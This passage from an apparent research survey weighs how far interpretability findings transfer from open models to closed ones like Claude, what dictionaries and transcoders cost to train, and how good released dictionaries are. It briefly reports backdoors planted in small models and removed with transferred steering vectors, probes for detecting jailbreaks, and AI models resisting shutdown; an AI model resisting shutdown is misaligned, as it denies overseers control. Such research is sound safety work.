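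The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for dictionaries trained separately. Ognev and colleagues could also use one model's feature strengths to rebuild about three quarters of the variation in another's activations.

Some of this agreement exists because the training rewards it. The written descriptions of the features are more independent evidence, since nothing in the training required a feature to mean the same thing in every model. Descriptions of the shared features scored about as well as those for the separate dictionaries, though the comparison covered only features with a clear description. The four models were also small and had not been trained as assistants, which makes them very different from Claude.

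The most useful result for outsiders may be that researchers can add a new model to the dictionary later. They freeze the dictionary, train only an encoder and decoder for the new model, and reuse the existing descriptions. Anthropic could connect Claude to a public dictionary this way, but an outsider couldn't, because the training needs Claude's activations. The fit might also look good overall while missing features that only Claude has, which a safety researcher would want to know about.

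### Shared circuits

Similar features don't guarantee similar computations. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 open models from eight families on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is higher when the problems that produce similar activations in one model also do so in another, with 1 meaning the pattern is identical. They trained probes to predict whether each model would answer correctly, and split its layers where the probes first did better than chance. Average similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

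Usama and Chang conclude that models share ways of processing input more than ways of reasoning. The drop is large, but the evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the models had written any reasoning. Models with random weights also scored 0.864 against one another, higher than the 0.612 for trained models, so a high score can come from the models' design rather than anything they learned.

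Layer-by-layer results in *Surrogate Fidelity* seem to show the opposite. Agreement about which sentences mattered was below about 0.08 in the first half of the layers and reached 0.40 at the end. The two studies measure different things. CKA compares whole patterns of activations, while attribution compares movement along one direction, so models can apparently become less alike overall while agreeing more about the answer.

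Studies of circuits have a further problem, which is deciding when two circuits count as the same. Researchers often describe a circuit as a set of connections, or edges, and measure the overlap between two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{edges in both } C_1 \text{ and } C_2}{\text{edges in either}}$$

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.68 between GPT-2 and Llama on modular arithmetic and 0.49 on factual questions. Between Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, it reports overlaps of 0.82 and 0.74 on the same tasks. These figures would be encouraging for outside researchers, especially those who hope to learn about a large model by studying a smaller one in the same family.

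*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task within the same model and found average overlaps of only 0.30–0.66. In one case, a circuit reproduced 39% of the model's behaviour on a variant, while the variant's own circuit reproduced 93%. It would be strange if circuits in GPT-2 and Llama were more alike than circuits for slightly different tasks in one model. The two papers use different methods, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the cross-model paper may overstate the overlap because it pairs features whose activations are correlated. Without a within-model baseline from the same method, its figures are weak evidence of similarity between models.

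The general mechanism seems to carry over from one model to another better than the exact components do. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites work by Tigges and colleagues, who found that similar algorithms recur across model sizes and training checkpoints even when the components differ.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), a more recent example, studies the open reasoning model QwQ-32B on a puzzle about stacking blocks where the actions have misleading names. As the model works through the puzzle, its representations of the actions gradually come to depend less on the names. The same pattern appeared in four other open models, including ones from Nvidia and ByteDance. An outsider could reasonably guess that Claude does something similar, and someone with access to Claude's internals could use that guess to decide what to look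 for.

### Methods travel in both directions

Methods have the best record of transferring between closed and open models. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders were used first on Claude and later on open models. Anthropic researchers also developed crosscoders, which outside groups now use on open models.

Methods developed on open models have also worked on closed ones. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment* reports that researchers recovered mechanisms in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model whose weights were never public. Another example is the steering prompts Anthropic borrowed from Hua and his collaborators.

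This supports outside researchers who describe their work as building tools. It gives less support to those who want to explain closed models, because only someone with access to Claude can use a tool that works on it. A method may also run on a new model but give unreliable answers, so it needs some checking on each new model.

### The evidence for small analogs

The analog proposal by Upadhyay and colleagues depends on safety interventions found in a small model also working reliably in a much larger related model. One of their two main sources, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025), supports a more limited claim.

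Lee and colleagues transfer steering vectors between models of different sizes. Every language model has the token vectors $u_t$ from the probability formula above, so the researchers take 100,000 tokens and find the matrix $A$ that best converts the small model's vectors into the large model's. They then apply the same matrix to a steering vector $s$:

$$A\,u_t^{\text{small}} \approx u_t^{\text{large}}, \qquad s^{\text{large}} = A\,s^{\text{small}}$$

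In most cases, steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 had a similar effect on the 8B version to vectors made in the 8B model itself. The tests covered seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. Vectors for reducing toxic language also worked between sizes of GPT-2.

According to Upadhyay and colleagues, the transferred Llama vectors reproduce the full effect of the originals, and token vectors keep almost the same arrangement across model sizes. Lee and colleagues are more cautious. They found low similarity between sizes of Gemma 2 and didn't try to steer those models. In the larger Llama models, the similarity holds for the output vectors but not for the separate input vectors. The Llama tests also used questions with two possible answers, so they don't show what happens in a long conversation.

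Findings might transfer better from an analog, since the lab would train it to resemble the frontier model. But Gemma 2 shows that findings don't always transfer between models in the same family.

The other main source is work by Oozeer and colleagues, which Upadhyay and colleagues summarise. Oozeer's team planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, in small open models. A steering vector from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters reportedly cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5% in a larger Qwen and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The transfer from Qwen to Llama is encouraging, but a planted backdoor may be easier to remove than behaviour a model picked up during ordinary training. The position paper also cites research in which a weak model's answers helped to train a stronger one, but that research concerns training labels and provides little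 evidence on whether two models share mechanisms.

More recently, *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) transferred directions associated with unsafe tool use from small open models to larger related models with up to 70 billion parameters, but the method needed activations from both models.

The main difficulty for outsiders is that Lee's method requires the large model's token vectors, and using the result requires changing that model's activations. A university group could find a promising vector in an analog of Claude, but Anthropic would have to convert it, apply it and report what happened. This would probably take Anthropic little work and be more informative than assuming the vector works, but the group would still have to trust Anthropic's report.

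### Safety conclusions

Conclusions about whether a particular model is safe are the hardest to transfer, and sometimes they don't hold even for the next model from the same company. Hua, for example, reported that steering had little effect on Opus 4.5, unlike on Sonnet 4.5. The clearer prompt that stopped Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting shutdown didn't always stop OpenAI's Codex models.

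An auditor wants to know what is unusual about a particular closed model, and those unusual features are the ones an open surrogate is least likely to share. Someone studying language models in general can accept more uncertainty. If a mechanism appears in several unrelated families of open models, it is reasonable to guess that a closed model has something like it, and the guess becomes safer as more families are found to have it.

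Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring how well a surrogate matches its target before relying on it. Outsiders can't run even the simplest of the paper's tests on Claude and GPT-5 models. Anthropic and OpenAI could make that test possible by returning output probabilities, which would reveal far less about a model than its activations would.

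## What dictionaries and circuit tracing cost at scale

If Anthropic gave a university group access to Claude's activations, the group could train a probe within a day. Training dictionaries for every layer would take far more computation and storage, as Google DeepMind's two sets for its open models show. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that they used over 20% of the computation that trained GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. For Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025), Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters.

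The first Gemma Scope took about a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3, which used about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. An H100, a common AI processor (GPU), performs about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour at half its top speed, so Gemma Scope took the equivalent of about 35,000 H100-hours. That is about half a year on a university server with eight H100s, or about three and a half hours for a company with 10,000 of them.

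### Collecting and storing activations

The first step is to run the model on a lot of text and record its activations. Running a model takes about $2ND$ operations, compared with $6ND$ for training, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For a 27-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens, running the model takes about 30 H100-hours. Recording every layer takes no more computation than recording one, but it produces much more data to move and store.

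Suppose the model has 62 layers and 5,376 activations per token in each, which makes it about the size of Gemma 3 27B. At two bytes per activation, recording one place in every layer takes

$$10^9 \times 62 \times 5{,}376 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 6.7 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes},$$

or about 670 terabytes. That would fill 34 large hard drives. A transcoder needs twice as much, because it learns from both the input and the output of each layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes tokens one at a time. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in their 2025 review *The Circuits Research Landscape*, put the storage for a billion tokens from a much smaller model, Llama 1B, at over 130 terabytes. The same calculation gives 131 terabytes for 16 layers of 2,048 activations, recorded in two places.

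Labs train many dictionaries on the same activations, so they store them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10–100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. They used four bytes per activation value, so 8 billion tokens from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 tebibytes. Training a single sparse autoencoder without delays required reading over a gibibyte per second from disk, so the team built shared servers that read each batch once and sent it to several training runs.

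Google's calculation may not apply to a university, which would have to buy or rent the disks. If regenerating the activations takes 30 GPU-hours, storing 670 terabytes makes sense only for a group planning many training runs. The usual alternative is a rolling buffer, which holds a small random sample of activations and replaces it as training proceeds. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a buffer that holds activations for 163,840 tokens. In the 62-layer example, it would take up about 220 gigabytes, which fits in the main memory of a large server.

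A buffer mixes the tokens less thoroughly than a full shuffle. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reported significantly worse results from training without shuffling. In the later review, which several of the same people worked on, skipping the shuffle made training less stable but barely affected the finished dictionary. A buffer is probably good enough, since it shuffles the tokens at least partly.

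Researchers can also compress the activations. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report in *CLT-Forge* that they reduced the storage for Llama 3.2 1B's activations on 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to 4. However, they give the compression factor as at most 3.6, which would leave about 5.6 terabytes at best. Their method also rounds the activations, which adds a 12.5% error to the reconstruction.

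### Training many dictionaries

Researchers usually need more than one dictionary because they can't tell in advance how large or sparse it should be. Gemma Scope has more than 400 sparse autoencoders in its main release, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, each trained on 4–16 billion tokens.

Finding good settings can take longer than training the final dictionaries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that training a transcoder for a single layer usually took about three hours on one H200, a newer GPU. Training runs and comparisons of settings for one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 hours, while training five complete sets of transcoders for all the model's layers took about 140.

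The figures that companies have disclosed for closed models are now mostly of historical interest. Lieberum and colleagues point out that the 2024 dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet (over 30 million features) and GPT-4 (16 million) each concentrated on a single layer. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues described cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku with up to 30 million features across all layers. The largest was trained on about 16 billion tokens. These numbers aren't enough to work out the cost, which also depends on the number of layers and activations in each model.

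Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much compute a cross-layer transcoder would take for Google's open models. They expected about 210 H100-hours for Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million features and a billion tokens, and 3,844 for Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens. At the $12.29 an hour that Upadhyay and colleagues assumed for their analog, the two would cost about $2,600 and $47,000.

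### Why cross-layer transcoders grow so quickly

Each feature has an encoder, which is a list of numbers for reading activations, and a separate list, called a decoder, for each layer it writes to. A feature in an ordinary transcoder writes to one layer, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to its own layer and every later one. In a 62-layer model, a first-layer feature therefore has 62 decoders and a second-layer feature has 61. A cross-layer transcoder for $L$ layers has $L(L+1)/2$ connections between layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples its size.

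Let $n$ be the number of activations per token in each layer and $m$ the number of features per layer. With $L = 62$, $n = 5{,}376$ and $m = 16{,}384$, the two designs have

$$\text{cross-layer: } mn\left[L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right] \approx 177 \text{ billion parameters}$$

$$\text{per-layer: } mn \cdot 2L \approx 11 \text{ billion parameters}$$

If both versions have the same number of features, the cross-layer one is 16 times as large as the per-layer one and more than six times as large as the model it is meant to explain. But Ameisen and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder needs far fewer features to perform equally well, and that it did at least as well as per-layer transcoders with the same training compute.

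By the $6ND$ rule, training the 177-billion-parameter version on a billion tokens would take roughly 590 H100-hours, compared with 36 for the separate transcoders. These are best-case figures. Draye and colleagues needed 136 H100-hours (17 hours on eight GPUs) to train a cross-layer transcoder on Llama 3.2 1B, while the rule predicts about 20. At the same efficiency, the 177-billion-parameter version would take about 4,000 H100-hours.

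A university could get 4,000 GPU-hours by running an eight-GPU server for three weeks, but the transcoder wouldn't fit in the server's memory. According to Lindsey and colleagues, each parameter can be stored in two bytes, but Adam, the usual training algorithm, generally needs two more four-byte numbers per parameter. At ten bytes per parameter, the transcoder takes up 1.8 terabytes, while eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. The university would need at least three such servers with a fast connection, and more to leave room for the calculations. Separate transcoders avoid this problem because researchers can train them one layer at a time.

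### Sparse kernels and sharding

Most of the computation in a cross-layer transcoder is unnecessary. The transcoder in the example has about a million features, of which perhaps a few hundred are active on any token, but ordinary matrix multiplication also processes the zeros from inactive features. A sparse kernel, which is a low-level GPU program, avoids this by looking up only the decoders of active features. Google DeepMind reports in the technical paper for Gemma Scope 2 that with sparse kernels, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than the square of that number.

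It is unclear how much the release depended on sparse kernels. The team presents them in the introduction as part of its solution. In an appendix, it writes that it used them for most multi-layer training but didn't find them worth extending to its main type of dictionary.

Sparse kernels reduce the computation but not the number of parameters, so developers split the parameters across many GPUs, which is called sharding. Usually, each GPU holds some of the features and computes their contribution to every layer's output. The GPUs then have to add up their results, and Ameisen and colleagues note that this multiplies network traffic by the number of layers.

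They suggested splitting the decoders by output instead, so that the GPUs would exchange only the active features, but they hadn't tried it. Zhuo and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, tried it in 2026 on Qwen3-8B with 128 GPUs. The new arrangement cut the time per training step from 1.03 seconds to 0.55, and the best sparse kernel cut it to 0.36. Over the roughly 390,000 batches in a full run, going from 1.03 seconds to 0.36 would reduce the total from about 14,000 GPU-hours to about 5,000.

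Their transcoder also activates a fixed number of features per token, so it needs fewer trial runs than JumpReLU, the more common method, in which developers adjust a penalty until about the right number are active. In the ByteDance comparison, JumpReLU had 452 active features when the target was 360, and 41% of its features had stopped activating, compared with 3% for the new method. The same team developed the new method and tuned JumpReLU, so the real difference may be smaller.

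The table compares the cross-layer transcoders above. The Gemma 2 rows are estimates by Anthropic's researchers, and the last two rows are calculated from the figures above. The running times in the last column assume that the transcoder would fit in memory.

| Model | Features | Tokens | GPU-hours | Time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0 million | 0.3 billion | 136 | 17 hours |
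| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 | 26 hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 | 20 days |
| Qwen3-8B, with sparse kernels | 1.2 million | 3.2 billion | About 4,900 | 26 days |
| 62-layer example | 1.0 million | 1 billion | 590 at best, perhaps 4,000 | 3 to 21 days |

Companies run into these limits too. Zhuo and colleagues say computing costs kept them from training anything larger. Google DeepMind saved time by building its multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones it had already trained, but it still made cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

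Spending more on larger dictionaries also brings slow improvement. The Qwen transcoder leaves 27% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, and doubling the number of features reduces the unexplained part by about a tenth. If that trend continued far beyond the sizes tested, halving the unexplained part would take about 76 times as many features.

### Labelling features and tracing circuits

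After training, researchers have to work out what each feature represents. They usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. They can then check the description by asking a model to predict from it which other texts will activate the feature.

Analysing a dictionary's features can take more compute than training it. In *Circuit Insights* (2025), recording which features were active on 24 million tokens took about 5 hours on one A100, an older GPU, and analysing the inputs for 1,000 features took about 8 hours. At that rate, analysing the million features in the 62-layer example would take about 8,000 GPU-hours, and analysing Haiku's 30 million would take about 240,000.

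*Circuit Insights*, however, analyses features more thoroughly than ordinary labelling does, and researchers rarely need a label for every feature. Draye and colleagues collect the strongest examples for all features in one pass through the text and make written descriptions optional, so a researcher could label only the features that appear in a circuit.

Circuit tracing also requires new computation for every prompt. To find what influenced each active feature, researchers run a separate backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. With 360 active features per token, as in the Qwen transcoder, a 20-token prompt needs 7,200 backward passes. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes reduce this number by starting from the answer and following only the most influential features.

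Researchers also remove the less important parts of the finished map, leaving about a tenth of the features and one in 500 of the connections. The map often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections to read. Zhuo and colleagues call their test on just 100 prompts "a substantial evaluation". In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, one map explaining a steering direction took about 3 GPU-hours.

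### Cheaper substitutes

Researchers can answer many questions without a dictionary. A probe trained on 10,000 prompts, with one list of 5,376 activations from each, needs about 108 megabytes of data and can run on a laptop once someone has collected the activations. A steering direction can come from a single pair of prompts, as it did in Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5.

Researchers who don't know which concept to look for can train a dictionary on fewer layers. A billion tokens from one layer of the 62-layer example take up about 11 terabytes. For every size of Gemma 3, Google DeepMind also trained crosscoders that cover only four layers, spread through the model. With 16,384 features per layer, a four-layer crosscoder for the example would have about 1.2 billion parameters instead of 177 billion. Researchers could use it to trace a concept from one of those four layers to the next, but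 they would miss whatever happens in between.

Another option is to train a separate transcoder for each layer. In Lindsey and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, these performed worse than cross-layer transcoders, but not dramatically. The same review describes "incremental" transcoders, whose features share decoders, so they need about as many operations as separate transcoders. With an extra direct connection from input to output, incremental transcoders performed about as well on GPT-2 as cross-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters. The researchers were still working out how significant that result was, and GPT-2 is a very small model.

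Researchers may even be able to skip training transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues expect circuit maps made from a model's own neurons to produce plenty of interesting results. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". If that holds for large models, some of the money spent on transcoders goes toward finding features that the model already has as neurons.

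Natural language autoencoders are the main new alternative, but training them also takes a fair amount of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the main training stage took about 580 GPU-hours to cover only one layer.

### Whether cost or access is the tighter limit

University budgets vary too much for one figure to be typical, but recent projects give some idea of what academic groups can do. Chen and colleagues' study of induction heads took about 800 A100-hours. Draye and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto and the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, trained their cross-layer transcoder on one eight-GPU server. A well-equipped group can therefore afford probes, steering, single-layer dictionaries and cross-layer transcoders for small models. It probably can't afford to train a cross-layer transcoder for a model with tens of billions of parameters, mainly because training would require several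 servers at once.

Access usually limits outside research on closed models more than cost does. In some audits, labs have found the cheapest methods the most useful, but outsiders can't use these methods on Claude because they lack the necessary access.

Cost would matter more if outsiders wanted to trace circuits in a frontier model, because few universities could afford to train the dictionaries. But a lab that has already trained dictionaries for its own research could let outsiders use them on its servers, and they would pay only for their own experiments. This is a good reason for access agreements to cover a lab's interpretability tools as well as the model's activations.

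Anyone can download the largest open models, such as Kimi K3, but a university without the hardware to run them can't collect the activations needed to train even a single-layer dictionary.

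## Released dictionaries as material for outside research

Groups that can't afford to train dictionaries can often download them. Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Fudan University and the startup Goodfire have all published dictionaries for open models. Outside researchers who use them depend on the publishers' choice of models and layers. Several groups have started to check how good the published dictionaries are.

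### What is available

Gemma Scope 2 is the most complete set. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it covers five sizes of Gemma 3, each in a base version and a chat version. Every layer has sparse autoencoders for three places: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Each place has four autoencoders, one for each combination of two dictionary sizes (about 16,000 and 262,000 features) and two sparsity levels. For the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, that makes 744 sparse autoencoders per version, not counting the transcoders.

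Alibaba's set is simpler. *Qwen-Scope* lists 544 sparse autoencoders, two for each layer of seven models, all for the residual stream. Two of the models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks.

Dictionaries for larger models cover much less of the network. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes sparse autoencoders for one layer of each model. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduces two for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

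| Release | Publisher | Models | Largest size | Layers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 | 27B | All in the 2B and 9B models, some in the 27B | Sparse autoencoders |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | All | Sparse autoencoders |
| Llama dictionaries (January 2025) | Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | Layer 19 and layer 50 | Sparse autoencoders |
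| R1 dictionaries (April 2025) | Goodfire | DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | Layer 37 | Sparse autoencoders |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, base and chat | 27B | All | Sparse autoencoders, transcoders, four-layer crosscoders; cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest sizes |
| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 35B | All | Sparse autoencoders |

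Fudan's team also published dictionaries for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1. The dictionaries are listed on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, under *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* (2025).

A dictionary's terms of use can depend on the company that made the underlying model. The download page for Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* lists Meta's Llama 3.3 licence, which also covers the model itself. Documentation is uneven too. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) notes that EleutherAI stated a training budget of 8.2 billion tokens for two of its Pythia releases but gave none for a third.

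### What fits on one graphics card

A dictionary is usually much smaller than its model. Goodfire's file for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B takes up 4.3 gigabytes, while the model takes up about 140 at two bytes per parameter. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5-9B each fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card with a dictionary for one layer. Gemma 3 27B takes up about 54 gigabytes, so it needs a data-centre card.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model sometimes answers English prompts partly in Chinese. She collects one set of responses with the problem and one without, runs both through the model, and uses the dictionary to convert the activations into feature strengths. For each feature $j$, she compares the average strength in the two sets:

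$$s_j = \bar f_j(\text{with Chinese}) - \bar f_j(\text{without})$$

The features with the largest $s_j$ are candidates. To test one, she steers the model along its direction, $h' = h + \alpha d_j$, with a negative $\alpha$ to suppress the feature. The Qwen team looked for strongly active features in one such response and found a Chinese-language feature. When they suppressed it, the model answered entirely in English. The team chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the method works. However, anyone with the weights can repeat the experiment, which isn't true of Anthropic's investigation of language-switching in Opus 4.6.

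Google DeepMind suggests starting with dictionaries of about 64,000 or 256,000 features and a medium level of sparsity. For circuit tracing, it recommends the all-layer transcoders, with 16,000 features if computing power is limited.

Released dictionaries also let outside researchers make broad comparisons. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether the written descriptions of features still apply when a text changes language, script or wording. The study uses public dictionaries and descriptions for every layer of Gemma 3 27B, then repeats its main analyses on two smaller Gemma models and on Llama 3.1 8B. The general pattern held in all four models. Few university groups could have trained dictionaries for that many layers to check one result.

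Most researchers can't run R1, so Goodfire published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. People can use these to see what the features seem to represent, but they still need to run the model to test a feature.

### How releases influence what people study

Researchers have a strong incentive to choose a model that already has dictionaries. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) tested a new training method on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and used Gemma Scope for comparison. Gemma 2 2B dates from 2024, and Gemma 4 had already been out for six months.

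Choosing a model with released dictionaries makes scientific sense because someone with a new way to train dictionaries can compare their results with Google's on the same layer and pay only for their own training runs. Some groups have also moved to newer dictionaries. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, uses Gemma Scope 2. Two papers are too few to tell how many researchers would have chosen a different model if they'd had dictionaries for it.

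Released dictionaries limit the methods outside researchers can use. Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B covers only layer 50, so researchers can't use it to follow a feature into layer 51. Qwen-Scope has no transcoders, so a researcher who wants to trace circuits with them has to train some or switch to Gemma. Six of Qwen-Scope's seven models are base versions, which are less suitable for studying how an assistant behaves.

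Publishers may also remove features before release. Goodfire deleted about 30% of the features in its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary and 3.5% of those in its 70B dictionary. The deleted features included ones that never activated and harmful ones, which mostly related to graphic descriptions of crimes. A safety researcher studying how Llama represents crime may therefore find no relevant features in the dictionary, even if the model has them.

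Training courses may reinforce these habits, since newcomers who learn on Gemma may well do their first projects on it. Google DeepMind said that ARENA, a programme that teaches interpretability and other AI safety skills, would update its exercises to use Gemma Scope 2.

Groups can train their own dictionaries when they need to. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology requests, trained one for Gemma 4 because Google had not released a Gemma Scope for that model. It also trained a dictionary of 6,144 features for Gemma 2 2B on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory, but its main Gemma 2 results used Google's dictionary.

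### Why Google released them anyway

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders before the company published Gemma Scope 2. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision earlier in 2025. They had tested whether features could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

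The team expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than an ordinary probe, which uses all the activations and might pick up irrelevant patterns. But the ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A classifier using one feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features fit them, but did noticeably worse than the probe on new jailbreaks.

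Part of the problem was that Google had trained the chat dictionaries in the original Gemma Scope on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations. Training them further on real chat responses closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on activations the dictionary had rebuilt than on the original ones, which suggests that the dictionary was discarding useful information.

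Kantamneni and Engels (2025), outside researchers at MIT, tested probes built from features when data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data. They also found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own negative result wasn't enough by itself to change their research direction, but that several negative results together were.

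The researchers still considered the dictionaries useful for exploring a model without a clear hypothesis. For example, features had helped them notice that harmful and harmless prompts in their own data were formatted differently. Google DeepMind later made the same distinction, saying that dictionaries help people discover things they weren't looking for, but that building a dataset usually works better for answering a specific question. This helps explain Google's release, which also addressed the earlier weakness by training the chat dictionaries further on the chat models.

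### A test of the published error scores

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used several of these releases to check a standard measure of quality that publishers often report, which is how much of the variation in a model's activations a dictionary reproduces. In many models, a few tokens produce enormous activations that can put up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. A dictionary that reproduces this direction gets an excellent score even if it does badly on everything else.

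Let $w$ be the share of variation along the dominant direction, and $U$ the fraction a dictionary leaves unexplained:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

Dictionaries usually reproduce the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero and $U_{\text{rest}} \approx U_{\text{total}}/(1-w)$. The two University of Chicago researchers trained dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of all variation but left 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction unexplained.

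They then ran released dictionaries on new text and compared the share of variation left unexplained outside the dominant direction with the share left unexplained overall. The share outside that direction was only 1.02–1.05 times the overall share for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, but 2.1 times for Gemma Scope 2. A Gemma Scope 2 dictionary that appears to leave 10% of the variation unexplained would typically leave about 21% unexplained outside the dominant direction.

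Qwen-Scope had by far the worst ratio, 98.8, mostly because people use it on extreme activations that Alibaba left out of training. Alibaba didn't publish its cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried three. Each removed about 0.8% of activations, and the ratio fell to about 1.03. Anyone using Qwen-Scope should probably exclude extreme activations too.

The dominant direction can also mislead researchers about which features matter. They often choose features by switching them off one at a time and seeing which removals damage the model's predictions most. To test this method, Delisle and Tan trained the same dictionary from several random seeds and looked for matching features. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

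This happens because many different combinations of features can rebuild the dominant direction. Each training run finds its own combination, in which the features' other effects cancel out. Switching off one feature stops those effects from cancelling and damages the model, so the feature looks important.

An easy fix for existing dictionaries is to ignore features that point partly along the dominant direction, which make up less than 4% of the total. Of the top 50 remaining features, 77.5–96% recurred across runs. With the corrected rankings, the success rate for changing whether a model wrote "is" or "are" rose from zero to 32% on Pythia 1.4B and stayed at 64–65% on Gemma 2 2B.

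Papers that ranked features this way in GPT-2, the larger Pythia models or Qwen 2.5 are therefore worth rechecking. Work on Gemma 2 is safer, because 87–92% of its most important features already recurred across seeds. Gemma Scope 2 is probably safer too, because its ratio of 2.1 implies that the dominant direction holds roughly half the variation. The problem appeared in every model where that share was at least 93%, but not in Gemma 2, where it was 70–78%. The conclusion about Gemma Scope 2 is only an inference, since the comparison across seeds used small dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens. Repeating the comparison for a Google release would require training a second version from a different seed.

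### Dictionaries with random parts

More fundamentally, a dictionary could pass the usual tests without learning what the model represents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four dictionary designs on artificial activations created from 3,200 known features. Three of the designs explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. These three included JumpReLU, the design behind both Gemma Scope sets. The fourth, TopK, which Alibaba used, recovered 43%. However, the artificial features activated independently of one another, unlike features in a real model.

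The group then trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with versions that kept some parts random. In the most successful version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. This version scored 0.88 on a test of whether written descriptions of features predicted when they would activate, against 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary. It did as well as the fully trained dictionary on a test of targeted edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for Parisians.

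These results are less damaging than "random" suggests. The directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but training could still add a component of up to 0.6 in any new direction. That is a substantial change, since two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When the group froze the directions completely, the score for targeted edits fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training. Completely frozen directions did match the trained dictionary in one test of whether a single feature could identify a concept such as sentiment, but with more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will fit by chance.

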